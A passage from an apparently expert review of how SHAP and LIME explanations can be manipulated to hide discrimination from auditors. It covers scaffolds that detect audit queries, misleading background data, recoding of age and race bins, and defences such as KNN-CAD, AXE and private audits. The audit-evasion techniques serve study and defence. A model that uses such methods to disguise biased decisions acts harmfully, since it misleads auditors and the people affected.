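Ann is 30, with 13 years of education and a score of 0.25. None of the other three applicants shares her age or her years of education, so once either is known, the average over matching people is her own score. Whichever feature comes first therefore accounts for the whole drop from 0.55 to 0.25, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature −0.15. KernelSHAP gave −0.20 to age and −0.10 to education. The even split is weak evidence about the lender's rule, because it arises from having only four rows, far too few to show what people of Ann's age are usually like.

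Larger datasets have the same problem, because few people match on several features at once. Frye and colleagues offer two ways round it. One trains a generative model, a variational autoencoder, to invent plausible values for the missing features. The other trains a second network $g$ to predict the model's output from part of a row, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr|^2$$

over real rows and random subsets of features. The error is smallest when $g$ equals the conditional average. On a dataset about drug use with only ten yes/no features, the team could compute that average directly, which gave an error of 0.0436. The second method came close, at 0.0441, against 0.0536 for the generative model and 0.0634 for splicing. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative method.

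The second method should also be safer against a scaffold, because it queries the model only on real rows. The generative method submits invented rows, which a good enough detector might learn to recognise.

Frye and colleagues tested whether conditional Shapley values could be manipulated by fine-tuning, using census records of 49,000 people. They trained a network to predict who earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on any change in output when a person's sex was switched. Dimanov and colleagues had penalised the gradient, which can miss a jump in output between the two values for sex. The fine-tuned network agreed with the original on about 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

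Marginal values can also be wrong without any manipulation. The team generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each, which were normally correlated. In 1% of the records, the first five features broke this pattern, and a model learned to identify these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest values. Marginal explanations failed to do this a quarter of the time with very little noise in the data, and two thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal explanations failed because splicing also broke the pattern, which created new outliers.

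Other researchers have kept LIME or SHAP but made the sampling more local or more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, describe three such methods that mitigate scaffolding. Neighborhood SHAP takes its reference rows from a local population, but Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear how good its explanations are compared with ordinary SHAP's, or whether they keep SHAP's mathematical properties. EMaP alters a row along directions chosen to preserve the shape of the data. CLIME uses rules to restrict LIME's altered copies, but an expert has to write the rules and the data must be discrete.

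None of this helps an auditor whose only data come from a dishonest vendor. Estimating conditional values also requires data, because the auditor has to learn which values occur together, and would learn the wrong pattern from a biased sample.

### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional values can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, prove this with a model that has two yes/no inputs and ignores one. Suppose half of all loan applicants own a home, and these are exactly the applicants over 40. One lender approves homeowners and ignores age, while another approves people over 40 and ignores home ownership. In both cases, an approved applicant has an output of 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference of 0.5 must be divided between the two features.

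| Shapley values | Lender's rule | Home ownership | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | approves homeowners | +0.50 | 0 |
| Marginal | approves people over 40 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Conditional | either | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Conditional values are the same for both lenders because their decisions are identical for every real applicant. Marginal values differ, but only because calculating them involves applying each lender's rule to people who don't exist, such as a homeowner under 40. The second lender could therefore reduce the marginal value of age to zero by switching to the first lender's rule, without changing anyone's decision.

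The dispute is mainly about whether that zero is deceptive. Frye and colleagues treat it as deceptive. They point out that if a vendor can deduce gender from the other features, it can give the model that deduction in place of gender itself, and the new model is exactly as biased as the old one. By Janzing and colleagues' criterion, the zero is correct because gender is no longer an input to the model.

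Janzing and colleagues support their criterion with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into a program. In real life a person's age and home ownership are connected, but typing a different age into the form doesn't change the entry for home ownership. They therefore argue that to measure an input's effect on the output, one should set that input and let the others vary as they usually do, which is what the marginal formula describes. They wrote the paper partly to stop people from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

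In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and illustrate each side with an experiment. For loans, they trained a model to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and, in that order, set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is the amount the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average.

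Their other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The team simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also assigned importance to genes the model didn't use. This helps a researcher who is looking for genes to test and doesn't need to explain the particular model.

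A discrimination audit partly serves both purposes. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of five-year mortality to health survey data without using body mass index, but the index still received a conditional attribution because it is correlated with waist size and other inputs. They note that an auditor could use this to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for an excluded protected feature, although a plain correlation analysis could too. But an auditor who sees a large conditional value for race can't tell whether the model uses race itself or something correlated with it.

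Conditional values also allow a new kind of manipulation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that someone has to choose which redundant features to include in the calculation, and this choice can change the explanation. In the homeowner example, adding a third column that always matches the other two would reduce the share of age from 0.25 to 0.17, and ten matching columns in total would reduce it to 0.05. A vendor could use this to lower the reported importance of a protected feature without changing the model.

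Researchers haven't settled on whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for decision trees, default to marginal ones. The second paper also names two software packages that estimate conditional values but don't provide confidence intervals with proven coverage, so it is hard for an auditor to tell whether a small value differs from zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a compromise that computes marginal values using only realistic combinations of feature values. Marginal values may be easier to understand. In a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity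 rating to a variant that draws every missing feature separately, which makes the artificial rows even less realistic.

### Looking for odd answers

An auditor can also keep testing the model on artificial inputs and check whether its outputs are consistent with its behaviour on real people. Carmichael and Scheirer do this with KNN-CAD (k-nearest-neighbours conditional anomaly detection). They assume that the auditor sees only final decisions, doesn't know what kind of model produces them, and has collected realistic data independently of the vendor.

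The auditor first records the model's decisions on these rows. For each new query, the method finds the nearest real rows and separates those with the same decision as the query from those with the opposite one. If $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ are the typical distances to the two groups, the score is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}$$

In the lender example, the biased rule approves only people aged 40 or over, but the scaffold approves an artificial 30-year-old with 16 years of education. If the nearest refused applicants are at a distance of 1 and the nearest approved ones at a distance of 4, this approval scores 1/5 = 0.2, whereas a refusal would have scored 0.8.

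A single odd answer does not prove manipulation, because unmanipulated models also give neighbouring inputs different decisions at their boundaries. So the detection step, CAD-Detect, compares the scores of all the explainer's queries with those of held-out real rows. It calculates the area under the cumulative distribution of the queries' scores and subtracts the corresponding area for the real rows. A large difference means that the explainer's queries received unusually many odd answers. The tests used the datasets and scaffolds of Slack and colleagues. Where an entry gives a range, it covers scaffolds with one and two decoys.

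| Dataset | LIME, no scaffold | LIME, scaffold | SHAP, no scaffold | SHAP, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separates the models with a scaffold from those without. For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer report that they detected every attack without false positives, but they found the workable thresholds from the same results. An auditor facing a new dataset wouldn't know where in that narrow range to set the threshold for LIME. The models without a scaffold were also very simple rules. A neural network that behaves erratically on artificial rows might cause a false positive.

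A second procedure, CAD-Defend, repairs the explanation. It discards queries with suspiciously low scores and generates new ones until LIME or SHAP has enough to use. On COMPAS, a scaffold with two decoys had reduced the agreement between LIME's ranking and the features the model used from 0.31 to 0.10, and CAD-Defend restored it to 0.31. The repaired explanations were nearly identical to those of the model without a scaffold.

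The method needs realistic data, which can be costly to collect, and many queries, which may cost money or alert the vendor. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test it on a vendor that switches the scaffold on only occasionally. The method also can't detect manipulation that leaves the model unchanged. If a lender picks a misleading background dataset for SHAP, the model's outputs are all consistent and the scores look normal.

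### SHLIME

Slack and colleagues found that LIME resists a poor detector but fails suddenly as the detector improves, while SHAP starts to fail with a weaker detector but does so more gradually. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the strengths of both methods by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value.

They repeated the 2020 experiment on COMPAS and got nearly identical results, then tested the product with detectors of varying quality. Its explanation accuracy, by their measure, stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. They conclude that the combination is more reliable than either explainer.

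The evidence for that is weak. It comes from one dataset, and the scaffolds were built to fool LIME or SHAP, not their combination. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. A vendor who knew about SHLIME could train one detector on queries from both methods.

Multiplying LIME and SHAP values is also an odd choice for this purpose. If either value for race is zero, the product is zero, however large the other is. Two negative values give a positive product, so the sign no longer shows the direction of the effect. And the products don't add up to the prediction, so they lack the efficiency property that made SHAP harder to fool. An auditor would probably learn more by comparing the LIME and SHAP charts, since a scaffold built for LIME didn't fool SHAP.

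### Checking whether an explanation predicts the decisions

An explanation that names the right features should help someone guess what the model will decide. Rawal and colleagues turned this idea into a score called AXE. For each person, AXE takes the features ranked most important in the explanation and finds the people in the real data who are most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's decision from the decisions those people received. The score is the share of correct predictions. AXE needs no artificial rows, so a scaffold cannot use them to switch rules.

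Rawal and colleagues studied Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions in different ways. A biased model and a scaffold around it belong to such a set. They rebuilt ten scaffolds on the three datasets from 2020 and scored explanations that each named a single feature.

| Dataset | Protected feature named | Decoy named | Another feature named |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.68 to 0.69 | 0.62 |
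| COMPAS | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.76 to 0.77 | 0.78 to 0.79 |

AXE ranked the correct explanation above the decoys in all ten cases, while two older scores, PGI and PGU, failed in three and seven cases respectively. PGI measures how much the output changes when the features that the explanation marks as important are altered, and PGU measures how little it changes when the remaining features are altered. Both scores query the model on altered rows, so the scaffold can manipulate them just as it manipulates LIME. For one German Credit scaffold, PGI was 0.148 for the explanation that named the decoy and only 0.032 for the one that named gender.

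The team wrote these explanations by hand and did not score the output of LIME or SHAP. The biased rules used only the protected feature, so it was bound to predict their decisions almost perfectly. In an ordinary credit model, where race is one influence among many, an explanation listing only race might score little better than guessing. For such single-feature explanations, AXE comes close to comparing the decisions each group received, which an auditor can do without an explainer.

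Rawal and colleagues say AXE can determine when a model uses a protected attribute, but it shows only that the decisions vary with the attribute. In the homeowner example, an explanation naming age and one naming home ownership would both score 1.00 for both lenders. AXE and conditional Shapley values share this limit because both use only real rows. AXE would also give a misleading score if the vendor had chosen those rows.

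### When the provider writes the explanation

The defences so far assume that the auditor can run tests, but a customer who is refused a loan usually has only a letter from the lender. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a lender that hides its real reasons to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and gives a false reason. They consider a service that users can reach only over a network and that supplies its own explanations. They construct an attack that hides the discriminatory features, which proves that a user can't rule out a lie from a single explanation.

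Suppose a lender refuses Ann a loan because she is under 40 but tells her that applicants need 14 years of education. She has 13, so the stated reason fits her case. To expose the lie, she would need to know about an applicant like Cat, who is 50 and got the loan with 12 years of education.

Several explanations can therefore contradict one another, but Le Merrer and Trédan find that the chance of spotting this is low in practical settings. As a rough illustration, if one pair of customers in 10,000 had received contradictory explanations, and pairs were independent, about 120 customers would have to compare explanations for an even chance of finding a contradiction. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of customers, so a regulator or consumer group that can collect many explanations has a far better chance than Ann.

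This result concerns explanations that the provider writes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* makes a much broader claim, that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair decision process. Its proof sketch assumes a scaffold, a model that behaves unfairly on the data it receives in use and fairly on the auditor's queries. If the auditor queries the model only on rows drawn from the same population as real applicants, no model can satisfy both conditions, and the argument doesn't apply. The survey also credits Anders and colleagues with an impossibility result for all explainers that satisfy certain axioms, but their theorem is about the gradients of smooth classifiers, and they also proposed a remedy.

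The survey makes a separate argument that still holds when the queries are realistic. To tell whether an explanation would change if only a person's race were different, an auditor needs assumptions about causes, because real data show each person with only one race. This is the same as the homeowner problem, and no explainer can solve it from the decisions alone.

Cryptography can rule out some false explanations, because a zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that prove the fair training of decision trees or the fairness of predictions on data received in use. Applied to explanations, such a proof could show that the lender ran a declared version of LIME on the model it had committed to,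 so it could no longer invent a reason as the bouncer does. The proof would not expose a scaffold, because LIME produces the misleading explanation even when it is run correctly on one. It would also confirm the result of SHAP with a hand-picked background, since that computation is correct too.

### Hiding the audit from the provider

Godinot and colleagues consider a provider that gives false answers once it recognises an audit. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

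Their audit checks fairness statistics rather than explanations. It compares how often a yes/no classifier makes a favourable prediction for each of two groups and fails the provider if the gap exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the provider knows which rows count, it has to change only two answers to hide a gap of 0.01 in an audit of 400 people, half from each group.

The proposed protocol, R²esPIR, uses private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which one. It has three steps.

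1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate rows.
2. The provider records its prediction for every row and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor secretly retrieves the answers for a random sample of the rows and computes the gap.

The provider can no longer correct just the audited rows. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it changes

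$$m=\left\lceil\left(|d_C|-\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)N_{\min}\right\rceil$$

answers, where $d_C$ is the true gap among the candidates, and $n_{\min}$ and $N_{\min}$ are the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and among the candidates. The theorem assumes that the auditor draws the sample uniformly at random and that the true gap is above the tolerance.

They describe this as a lower bound on the effort of cheating, but it is the number of changes that is enough to cheat, and fewer might also work. The same inequality gives a true minimum for a provider that wants to pass with probability above $\delta$ if the square root is subtracted instead of added. In their experiments, $\delta=0.2$, and the square root is larger than the gap to be hidden in all seven cases, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

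To catch changed answers, the auditor includes canaries, which are rows whose genuine predictions it already knows. The experiments compare a provider that hides half its gap in an ordinary audit with one that faces R²esPIR. With 50 canaries, the calculated chance of catching the provider rose from 68% to 90% for race on COMPAS. On a hate speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

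Most of this improvement comes from assuming that the provider removes its entire gap instead of half. The calculation uses this assumption because the samples were too small for the provider to be 80% sure of passing. Removing the entire gap doubles the share of changed answers and roughly doubles the chance of detection when that chance is small. A provider willing to accept about an even chance of passing could remove only half the gap, and the auditor would catch it about as often as in an ordinary audit. But that provider would fail the audit about half the time, whereas one that knows the audited rows can make sure of passing.

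Godinot and colleagues expect the protocol to work for other fairness measures, but they do not extend it to explanations. On its own, it would do little against scaffolding. A scaffold responds to how a row looks, regardless of who sent it, and LIME's altered copies would be as easy to spot in the candidate set as in an open audit. The protocol would work better with methods that need the model's decisions only on real rows, such as AXE or the second estimator of Frye and colleagues. The provider would then have to falsify its answers about ordinary applicants without knowing which ones the auditor would use.

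## 2025: Changing only how age and race are coded

Recording ages in ranges is ordinary practice, whereas a lender could hardly claim to have built a scaffold by accident. In 2025 Hwang and colleagues studied how much routine coding choices change SHAP explanations, and whether a vendor could use those choices to hide a model's reliance on age or race.

In a sensitivity experiment, they recoded a feature, trained a new model on the recoded data and explained the new model. In an attack experiment, they trained one model on the original data, froze it, and recoded only the rows that SHAP used. If the attribution for age falls, the retrained model may really use age less, but the frozen model uses it exactly as before.

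### Ann's age as a range

The lender from the earlier examples can carry out the attack by hand. Its rule is still 0.02 × age + 0.05 × years of education − 1, and it approves applicants who score at least 0.5. For the explanation, it sorts ages into "under 50" and "50 and over", the ranges in the hypothetical example that opens the 2025 study. The rule still needs a number for age, so the lender replaces each age with the median age of the applicants in its range. The three applicants under 50 are 30, 40 and 40, so their ages all become 40. Cat is the only applicant in her range, so her age stays 50.

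| Applicant | Age used | Score | Decision | Attribution of age | Attribution of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 (was 30) | 0.45 (was 0.25) | refused | −0.05 (was −0.20) | −0.10 |
| Bob | 40 | 0.60 | approved | −0.05 (was 0) | +0.05 |
| Cat | 50 | 0.60 | approved | +0.15 (was +0.20) | −0.15 |
| Dan | 40 | 0.75 | approved | −0.05 (was 0) | +0.20 |

The average age rises from 40 to 42.5, so Ann's attribution for age is now 0.02 × (40 − 42.5) = −0.05. Her attribution for education is still −0.10, so education now ranks first in her chart. The lender refuses her either way, but anyone who reads the new chart will think her schooling was the main problem.

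SHAP values add up to the difference between Ann's score and the average score. Ann's score rose by 0.20 and the average by 0.05, so this difference shrank from −0.30 to −0.15, which accounts for the missing 0.15. The SHAP values correctly explain a score of 0.45, which a 40-year-old with Ann's education would get, but the lender refused Ann on a score of 0.25.

Age became slightly more important for Bob and Dan, although their ages stayed the same. The lender recoded Ann as older, which raised the average age and left them a little below it. Recoding a feature can therefore raise its attribution for some people while lowering it for others.

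Other recodings have no effect. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, proved that a feature's Shapley value stays the same under any smooth transformation that can be undone, provided the model is adjusted to match. Their proof concerns conditional Shapley values, but the same is true of KernelSHAP, which gave Ann's age −0.20 whether the lender counted it from birth or from 18. Binning is different because an age of 30 can't be recovered from "under 50".

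Hwang and colleagues found a similar change for one person in their survey data. They sorted ages into 12 bins of equal width and gave everyone the median age of their bin. Age's rank fell from first to fifth, and the size of its attribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37. (The 0.99 comes from the chart's caption. The text gives −0.59 for the same bar.) If the bins ran from 17 to 94, the limits the team used in its later search, each spanned less than six and a half years. The recoding can have changed this person's age by only a few years. But the model combined many decision trees, whose outputs jump at particular ages, so a few years can be enough to cross several jumps.

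### The data and the codings

Both datasets come from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which built prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, sent by the US Census Bureau to about 3.5 million households a year. Ding and colleagues wanted to replace the Adult dataset, partly because its income threshold of $50,000 was so high for 1994 that only about one in nine women in the US earned more. Hwang and colleagues used the 2018 records for Virginia.

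| | ACS Income | ACS Public Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | whether a person earns more than $50,000 | whether a person has public health insurance |
| Who is included | people over 16 who work and have some income | people under 65 with an income below $30,000 |
| Rows | 46,144 | 25,524 |
| Features | 8, of which 5 categorical | 16, of which 13 categorical |

Neither dataset contains loan decisions, so the lender in the study is fictional, included only to make the predictions easier to picture. The model was trained with XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program.

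For age, the team compared equal-width bins with quantile bins, which hold roughly equal numbers of people. Quantile bins are narrow at ages with many people and wide at ages with few, so a single bin may cover everyone from late middle age upwards.

For race, they started from four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other), which already condense the survey's nine codes. They then grouped these in two ways. "One versus rest" keeps one category and merges the other three. The other merges particular categories, such as White with Black and Asian with Other.

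### Retraining on the new coding

In the sensitivity experiment, age looked more important the more bins it was split into. Its average attribution rose, its average rank moved towards the top, and it ranked first for a larger share of people. This happened with both kinds of bins. The increase makes sense because a model given only whether someone is under or over 50 has little information about age.

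The changes for individuals were much larger than the averages suggest. With five or ten bins on ACS Income, age moved up or down the importance ranking by as many as 20 places for some people. When age had been a person's most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. Hwang and colleagues plot the frequencies on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that extreme shifts were far rarer than small ones.

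Binning also affected some people more than others. The third age bin was the most volatile, and the effect differed between people the model had classified correctly and those it had misclassified. By choosing four or seven bins, a vendor could push age to fifth place or lower for many people like Ann in the original story, who deserved a loan and didn't get one. More bins made age more prominent on average, but evidently not for every group with every increase.

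Race lost importance on average under all the one-versus-rest codings. When the team kept White separate and merged everyone else, the average attribution fell only slightly, but far fewer people had race as their most important feature. Keeping only Asian separate sharply reduced both the average attribution and the number of these people. But for the few who still had race as their most important feature, its attribution was higher than before the merge. An average can therefore hide a small group for whom race is very important.

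None of this shows that SHAP described a model wrongly. If a lender trains a new model on "under 50" and "50 and over", the model will treat Ann's and Bob's ages the same, and a small attribution for age may be accurate. The new model may also rely more on features that partly reveal age, such as marital status. The study measured average attributions, average ranks and whether explanations matched decisions. These measures can't distinguish a model that discriminates less from one that discriminates through proxies.

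### One-hot coding and the 20 places

ACS Income has eight features, so age can move at most seven places in a ranking of those features. The shifts of 20 places are possible only because SHAP ranked a larger set of items.

XGBoost needs numeric input, so the team converted categorical features such as marital status with one-hot coding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. A divorced person has a 1 under "divorced" and a 0 under "married", "widowed", "separated" and "never married". SHAP then treats each column as a separate feature with its own attribution.

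Ding and colleagues' original task has ten features. The eight in the Virginia data are consistent with that list minus occupation and place of birth, which have very many categories. That would leave type of employment (9 codes), marital status (5), relationship within the household (18), sex (2) and race (9). Together with age, schooling and working hours, these would produce up to 46 columns, more than enough for a shift of 20 places.

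A rank among columns is hard to interpret. Most people have zeros in most columns, and many of those columns barely affect the prediction, so if age ranks near the middle, a small change in its attribution can move it past a dozen of them. Near the top, several columns can belong to the same feature. If age falls from first place to fifth, it may have been overtaken by four other features or by four columns that all encode marital status.

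Hwang and colleagues also describe what can happen when a medical model predicts a low risk of lung cancer for someone who doesn't smoke. The explanation can give large attributions to both "smoker = no" being 1 and "smoker = yes" being 0, although they record the same fact, or a large attribution to one and almost none to the other. To avoid this for race, the team added up the attributions of all the race columns.

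Amoukou and colleagues had shown that the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's one-hot columns generally differs from the Shapley value of the whole feature. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) likewise calls adding them up a "common misconception". The two differ because one-hot coding changes the number of players in the game. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a degree, belong to group A and do not belong to group B. If everyone belongs to exactly one of the two groups, the condition about group B is redundant for real people. An auditor compares an approved applicant from group A who has a degree with a refused applicant from group B who does not.

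| How SHAP sees the groups | Degree | Group A column | Group B column | Groups in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as one feature | 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 |
| as two columns | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

When group membership is coded in one column, the rule has two requirements and each gets half of the credit, but with two columns it has three requirements and each gets a third, so group membership seems to count twice as much as the degree. Adding up the columns' credit would be correct for a linear rule, where the columns don't interact, but decision trees usually do combine columns. Treating all the columns of a feature as a single player fixes this. The Owen value, a more refined version, first divides the credit among the features and then among each feature's columns.

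This complicates the results for race, because merging the White and Black categories removes a column as well as information about people. Removing a column could by itself change the summed attribution, and it is unclear how much of the drop this explains.

Later experiments avoided the problem by giving SHAP whole features and doing the one-hot coding inside the model. An explainer that changes the columns separately can create a person who belongs to several categories at once, which *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives as a further reason for this approach. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used a version of Adult in which 12 features became 106 columns, 15 of them for occupation.

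### Searching for convenient bins

In the attack experiment, the vendor looks for the coding that best hides a protected feature. The audit resembles the one Laberge and colleagues imagined for biased sampling, except that the vendor recodes the rows before the auditor receives them, and the auditor can't recode anything.

For age, the vendor chooses the edges of the bins. In simplified notation, Hwang and colleagues want to solve

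$$\max_{b_1<b_2<\dots<b_{k-1}}\;\text{rank}(\text{age})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{fidelity}\ge\epsilon$$

where $b_1,\dots,b_{k-1}$ are the edges between $k$ bins. First place has rank 1, so a high rank number means that age looks unimportant. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the attributions in the explanation add up to the decision that the model originally made. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, because the vendor could put everyone in one bin and age would get an attribution of zero.

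With four applicants, the lender can try every possible cut:

| Bins | Ann's attribution for age | Place of age in Ann's chart | Decisions that still match |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact ages | −0.20 | first | 4 of 4 |
| under 35; 35 and over | −0.15 | first | 3 of 4 |
| under 50; 50 and over | −0.05 | second | 4 of 4 |
| everyone together | 0 | second | 3 of 4 |

In the second and fourth rows, Cat's age becomes 40, her score drops to 0.40, and the explanation adds up to a refusal even though the lender approved her. If the lender requires every decision to match, it will choose the cut at 50.

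There are 77 places to make a single cut in the ages from 17 to 94, and more than 1.3 million ways to make four cuts. Testing each option means running SHAP on the whole dataset again, so the team used Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of computation.

1. Try a few sets of edges, and record the resulting rank of age and the fidelity.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the rank for edges not yet tried, and how uncertain each prediction is.
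3. Try the edges that look most promising, either because the predicted rank is high or because the uncertainty is large.
4. Update the statistical model and repeat.

They ran 300 iterations for each number of bins and required fidelity at least as high as with the same number of equal-width bins.

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) had already used Bayesian optimisation to search many models of similar accuracy for one whose SHAP values supported a conclusion the analyst had chosen beforehand. For features that could be manipulated this way, the optimiser found such a model about three times as fast as random sampling. But this method changes the model, whereas the attack on bin edges needs only one model.

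The search made age look less important than the exact ages did, or at worst about equally important. It mostly made age look less important than equi-width bins did, too. Its advantage shrank as the number of bins grew, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising many edges at once. That is plausible, since a perfect search could always imitate fewer bins by placing some edges side by side. The fidelity requirement may also have contributed, because finer bins preserve more decisions and so probably raised the fidelity the search had to reach. On Public Coverage, the search may also have wasted effort on edges that have no effect, such as one at 80, since nobody in that dataset is over 64.

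It is hard to tell how much the optimiser contributed without a comparison with 300 random sets of bin edges. With two bins it could hardly fail, because it had 300 trials, almost four times the number of possible cuts.

Bayesian optimisation of this kind doesn't work for race, whose categories have no order, so the team tried predefined merges instead. Four categories can be merged in 13 ways if at least two groups remain, and the team reports fidelity for five of these. Merging White with Black, and Asian with Other, made race far less important on both datasets, with its attribution coming close to zero on Public Coverage.

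They suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model, and that merging dilutes it. SHAP's arithmetic supports this. White and Black people presumably make up most of the Virginia sample, so after the merge most of SHAP's comparisons are between people with the same entry for race. Those comparisons contribute nothing to race's attribution. The merge also removes the comparison between Black and White applicants, which an auditor looking for racial discrimination would probably want most.

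### What fidelity measures

For the age attack, fidelity rose from 88.6% with two bins to 94.6% with seven on ACS Income, and from 94.4% to 97.4% on Public Coverage. For race, it was at least 98% for every merge on both datasets. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a vendor can hide a protected feature with little loss in the explanation's fidelity.

But fidelity in this sense is very little evidence that an explanation is right. SHAP receives the recoded row, and its values plus the average prediction always add up to the model's output for that row. The measure therefore compares the model's decision for the recoded row with its decision for the original one. Anyone could compute it without SHAP by giving the model the recoded rows and counting how many decisions change. Patel notes about a similar check that the sum is exact by construction and can't validate an explanation.

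Ann's score rose from 0.25 to 0.45, her attribution for age shrank by three quarters, and education replaced age as the main reason. She still counts as a perfect match because both scores are below 0.5. A stricter measure would compare the scores themselves.

The description of the measure in Hwang and colleagues' introduction also leaves out the average prediction. They explain that one adds up the feature weights and predicts the positive class if the sum is positive. After the recoding, Bob's attributions are −0.05 and +0.05, which add up to zero because his score equals the average. One has to add the average of 0.60 to tell that the lender approved him.

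An explanation that always added up to the more common decision would still match the decision for everyone who received it. Ding and colleagues report that the more common outcome accounts for 63% of people in the nationwide income data and 70% in the public coverage data, so 88.6% is less impressive than it sounds. If that rate held across all 46,144 people in ACS Income, about 5,300 would have an explanation that supports the opposite of the decision they received. An auditor who compared explanations with decisions would notice quickly.

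The higher figures for race may partly reflect how little the model used race. If merging two groups changes only 2% of decisions, race was probably decisive for few people even before the merge. Merging White with Black hid race best, but it also had the lowest fidelity on both datasets, at 98.1% and 98.0%.

### Which model the attack explains

Hwang and colleagues describe the attack in two conflicting ways. In their set-up, they write that they trained the model on the original data and then changed only the explainer's inputs. In the formal description, they write that the model "will always be trained on data with the transformed feature". If the second account is right, the attack would repeat the sensitivity experiment with better-chosen bins, and a small attribution for age might accurately reflect how the new model uses age.

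The team probably kept the model frozen when it recoded age, rather than retraining it. The example of the person whose age fell to fifth place uses a fixed model and median ages, and the summary of the contributions mentions avoiding retraining. The formal description numbers the bins 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the team can't have used those numbers with a frozen model. A model trained on exact ages would treat bin 3 as an age of three. Nobody in the income data is under 17, so every age at which the model's trees split would be higher than every bin number, and age would get an attribution of exactly zero for everyone, however many bins there were. The published results instead change gradually with the number of bins.

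Even under this reading, the analyst must decide what the model receives for a merged race category. Such a category has no median, and a model trained with separate columns for White and Black has no column for "White or Black". The analyst could enter everyone in the merged category as White, in which case SHAP explains how the model would have treated Black applicants if they were White. The analyst could also set both columns to zero, which would describe people of no recorded race, or of another race if a further column were set to 1. These choices can lead to different attributions.

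The paper also contradicts itself on a smaller point. One passage says that the search lowered fidelity more than equi-width bins did, but the search's constraint required fidelity to be at least as high as with those bins, and a chart caption says that it was.

If the model was frozen, an auditor with query access can submit Ann's age as 30 instead of the 40 listed in the prepared file, and see the score fall from 0.45 to 0.25. A column in which thousands of people share a handful of ages would be a reason to run this test. The scenario allows such queries and only bars the auditor from recoding the data. Hwang and colleagues offer no technical defence, but they recommend that audits cover data preparation decisions as well as the model.

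Binning can also have a legitimate purpose in explanations. Amoukou and colleagues sort continuous features into ten quantile bins to make conditional Shapley values more stable and easier to estimate. The resulting file might look much like one produced by an attack.

The study covers one US state and one type of model. The team did not compare the effect with the random variation between SHAP runs, which Patel later did for a different dataset. They also attacked age and race separately, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A vendor who wanted to hide the influence of both would have to recode both. Each recoding changes some people's decisions, so fidelity would probably fall further than it did for either feature alone. Hiding one feature could also make another more prominent, as Laberge and colleagues sometimes found with biased sampling.

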